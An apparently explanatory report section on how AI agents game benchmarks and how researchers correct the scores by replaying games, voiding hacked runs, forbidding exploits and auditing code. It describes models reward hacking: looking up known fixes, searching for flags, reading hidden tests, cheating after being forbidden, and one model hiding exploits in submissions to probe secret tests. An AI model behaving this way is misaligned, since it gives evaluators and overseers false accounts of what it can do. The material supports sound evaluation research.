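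Claude Opus 4.8's results show how misleading the solve rate can be. When the prompt didn't mention cheating, the model passed 19 of the 23 challenges, but only eight of them without cheating. With the milder prompt it passed 20, all without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that chance can change a model's result by about four challenges, so chance is unlikely to explain the increase from eight to 20 passes without cheating.

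Cheating raised GPT-5.4's score by much less than the fivefold inflation that Kouremetis and colleagues describe. The model passed ten challenges, two of them honestly, but it solved nine honestly with the milder prompt and seven with the stricter one. The fivefold figure reflects how many of its passes involved cheating.

In some of the 78 cheated passes, the agent may have solved the challenge itself, because a run counted as cheating if the agent searched for a solution, even if it found nothing useful. A similar case in a game would be an agent that opens an answer file and ignores it.

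Agents cheated successfully in 15.4% of these runs, far above the minimum of 0.3% that CAISI reported for Cybench, but the two tests used different models and different ways of detecting cheating. Of the 167 runs with cheating, 161 involved web searches, so the results are closer to those for hidden answers than those for logical bugs.

### Replaying the games with the bug fixed

Researchers can correct a win rate in several ways, and each gives a different answer in the worked example.

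| Remedy | Result in the example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the games with the bug fixed | About 55% | A second set of games |
| Count hacked wins as losses | 49% | A reliable detector |
| Discard hacked games | 70% | A reliable detector, and the loss of many hard games |
| Report the observed rate and the rate with hacked wins as losses | 79% and 49% | A reliable detector, and no single score |
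| Forbid exploits | About 55% if every agent obeys | A sentence in the prompt |
| Audit the code before testing | About 55% if the audit finds the bug | Expert time or an automated search |

Only a replay directly measures the win rate without the bug. The researchers fix the bug and let the agent play again with the same random seeds, the numbers a program uses to generate its random choices, so the agent faces the same secret words and shuffled boards.

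*Build, Don't Play* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes a simulator of the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds in which a seed and a list of actions reproduce a game exactly. An agent that can try moves in a copy with the same seed will see random events before they happen in the real game, so one of the project's standing rules is to give copied games a new seed.

Using the same seeds makes the comparison more precise. If the researchers in the worked example drew 100 new games at random, the number of easy ones would vary. This alone would add a standard error of about 3.5 points to the win rate:

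(0.9 − 0.2) × √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.035

The agent's own choices still vary because Roth and colleagues ran their models at temperature 1, where a model can respond differently to the same prompt. A single replay is therefore weak evidence about any one game, but the average over many games is a good estimate.

The fixed version should differ from the original only in the bug. If the agent could read the source code before, it should be able to read the corrected code in the replay. In the Wordle example, reading the code also narrowed down the secret word, which would help an honest player too. Removing the source file would therefore lower the win rate for a reason unrelated to the bug.

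Measuring how an agent performs after a flaw is fixed requires running it again, not just replaying its recorded moves. In Tower of Hanoi, the fixed program would reject the first illegal move, and the recording can't show what the agent would have done next. New runs can also reveal flaws that a repair missed. Luo and colleagues repaired a software task whose version history exposed protected information. Their first repair blocked the recorded exploit but left a readable copy of a hidden test elsewhere, and the agent read it in one of seven new attempts.

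Fixing a flaw can also take away legitimate tools. In another task, agents had to reconstruct a robot's geometry, and three models had passed by downloading a published description. Luo and colleagues blocked network access and gave each model three more attempts. Only one attempt succeeded, and in it Claude Fable 5 could not install a standard geometry library and wrote its own code to read the files. Some of the fall in the pass rate may therefore come from losing ordinary tools, a side effect that adding the missing size check in Tower of Hanoi does not have.

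In software tests, the pass rate after a flaw is patched can be far from both the original rate and the rate that counts exploits as failures. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports tests by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 87.1% of the tasks, and 63% of those passes came from looking up the known fix. Counting those passes as failures would give a score of about 32%. When Cursor removed the version history and restricted internet access, the model scored 73.0%. If its other passes and its failures stayed the same, it solved about three-quarters of the tasks it had previously passed by looking up the fix.

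Repairs can also change a ranking. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, led Claude Opus 4.6 79.2% to 76.3% before the restrictions. Afterwards it trailed 71.6% to 76.1%.

A replay of the altered TextArena games would take fairly little work. The software has a switch for each bug, so the researchers would only need to run another 900 games to cover all 12 models. A replay would be much harder for a test with unknown flaws, because the researchers would have to find the bugs before they could fix them.

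### Voiding hacked games or reporting both rates

Voiding a hacked game can mean counting it as a loss or leaving it out. The leaderboard for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, counts hacked runs as losses. A model judge reviews every passing run, and any run that exploited a loophole scores zero. Entrants can challenge the decision.

The choice between the two methods can matter a lot. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

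| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Similarly, if an agent used a bug in every attempt at a game's hardest level, discarding those attempts would leave no data for that level.

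Counting hacked wins as losses is the better method when researchers want a cautious estimate. If the detector catches every hack and the fix doesn't harm honest play, the win rate after patching can't be lower than this figure. But detectors miss some hacks, and those wins stay in the score. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may miss cases.

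Once a detector is in place, it takes no extra work to report the observed win rate beside the rate with hacked wins counted as losses. The difference between the two is the share of games won with a hack. The win rate after the flaw is patched usually lies between them, but it can be higher than both. An agent might waste its Wordle guesses on an exploit it doesn't understand and lose a game it would have won honestly. In the cybersecurity test, agents failed 89 of the runs in which they cheated, and might have passed some of them honestly.

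Kouremetis and colleagues recommend publishing the solve rate beside the pass rate. Their table is more useful than the two percentages alone because it also gives the number of failed attempts to cheat. Readers can use these counts to calculate the hack-free rate and the limits on the patched rate.

### Forbidding exploits

The easiest remedy is to forbid exploits in the prompt and have the agents play new games, rather than only reclassify old ones. If every agent obeys and otherwise plays as before, the win rate will be the same as if the flaws had been patched.

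Neither condition is certain to hold. With the strictest prompt in the Dreadnode test, agents still cheated in 8.5% of runs. Searching the web for solutions fell from 161 runs to 25, but looking for flags in the test's own files rose from 15 to 20. Seven models looked there only after the prompt had forbidden it. Banning one exploit may therefore lead some agents to another, although part of this change could be chance.

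A strict warning might also discourage legitimate work. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 20 challenges honestly with the milder prompt and 14 with the stricter one. The difference is larger than Kouremetis and colleagues would expect from chance, but a few large changes are not surprising among 22 models. In a game, an agent threatened with failure for cheating might avoid reading files it is allowed to read.

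Researchers should therefore keep the detector running after they forbid exploits. If it records almost no exploits, the win rate is a reasonable estimate of the patched rate. If it still records many, they have the same selection problem as before.

### Auditing the code before testing

An audit looks for flaws before any agent takes the test. It can let researchers fix a bug before it affects a win rate, though it doesn't estimate the win rate itself.

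Automated audits suggest that serious flaws are common. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) presents BenchJack, a system that searches for ways to score well on a benchmark without doing the tasks. It audited ten benchmarks for AI agents, and simple exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine. An agent determined to cheat could do the same, though this doesn't show that past scores on those benchmarks came from cheating.

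Even a long repair effort can miss many exploits. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 hours on repairs before releasing its second version. The auditors then found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One supposed solution was just a table of the 16 queries that the tests used. The auditors wrote a verified fix for each of the 23 tasks.

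Small games are easier to audit because they have fewer rules and simpler code. For example, a program can check every move in Tower of Hanoi. Larger games need repeated audits because a stronger agent may find a flaw that earlier agents missed.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of two coding models combined an audit with other remedies. They found that all four agent benchmarks they used were open to exploitation, removed the leaked version history, and published only scores from the repaired versions. They then checked their models' runs for the remaining ways to cheat and found no significant problem.

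### When a win through a bug is evidence of ability

A deliberate win through a bug can demonstrate skill, but often a different skill from the one the game is supposed to test. An agent that solves seven-disk Tower of Hanoi in 13 moves has noticed that the code doesn't enforce a rule and used this to plan a much shorter solution. This is good evidence that it can read code and plan, but not that it could carry out the 127-move solution without a mistake.

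Some bugs take much less skill to exploit. Filling a Sudoku grid with zeros takes almost no planning, so a win mainly shows that the agent found the bug. If an agent wins through an accidental illegal move, the win isn't even evidence that it found a bug.

Whether an exploit counts as a success depends on what the researchers want to measure. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol hiding exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests. A test of hacking ability could reasonably give credit for this. METR was measuring the ability to complete software tasks, so its standard method counted such attempts as failures.

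Researchers who want to measure how well agents find and use bugs should say in the prompt that exploits are allowed, since some agents may otherwise find a bug and not use it. They should also count the different bugs an agent uses rather than the games it wins with them, because ten Wordle wins through the same padding error may all come from one discovery.

A win through a bug doesn't show that the agent lacks the intended skill either. In the worked example, the agent would have won only a fifth of its hacked games without the bug, but Claude Opus 4.8 could solve most of the tasks whose answers it had looked up. The agent that "found" NetHack's Oracle by hallucinating could also find the real one, though less often.
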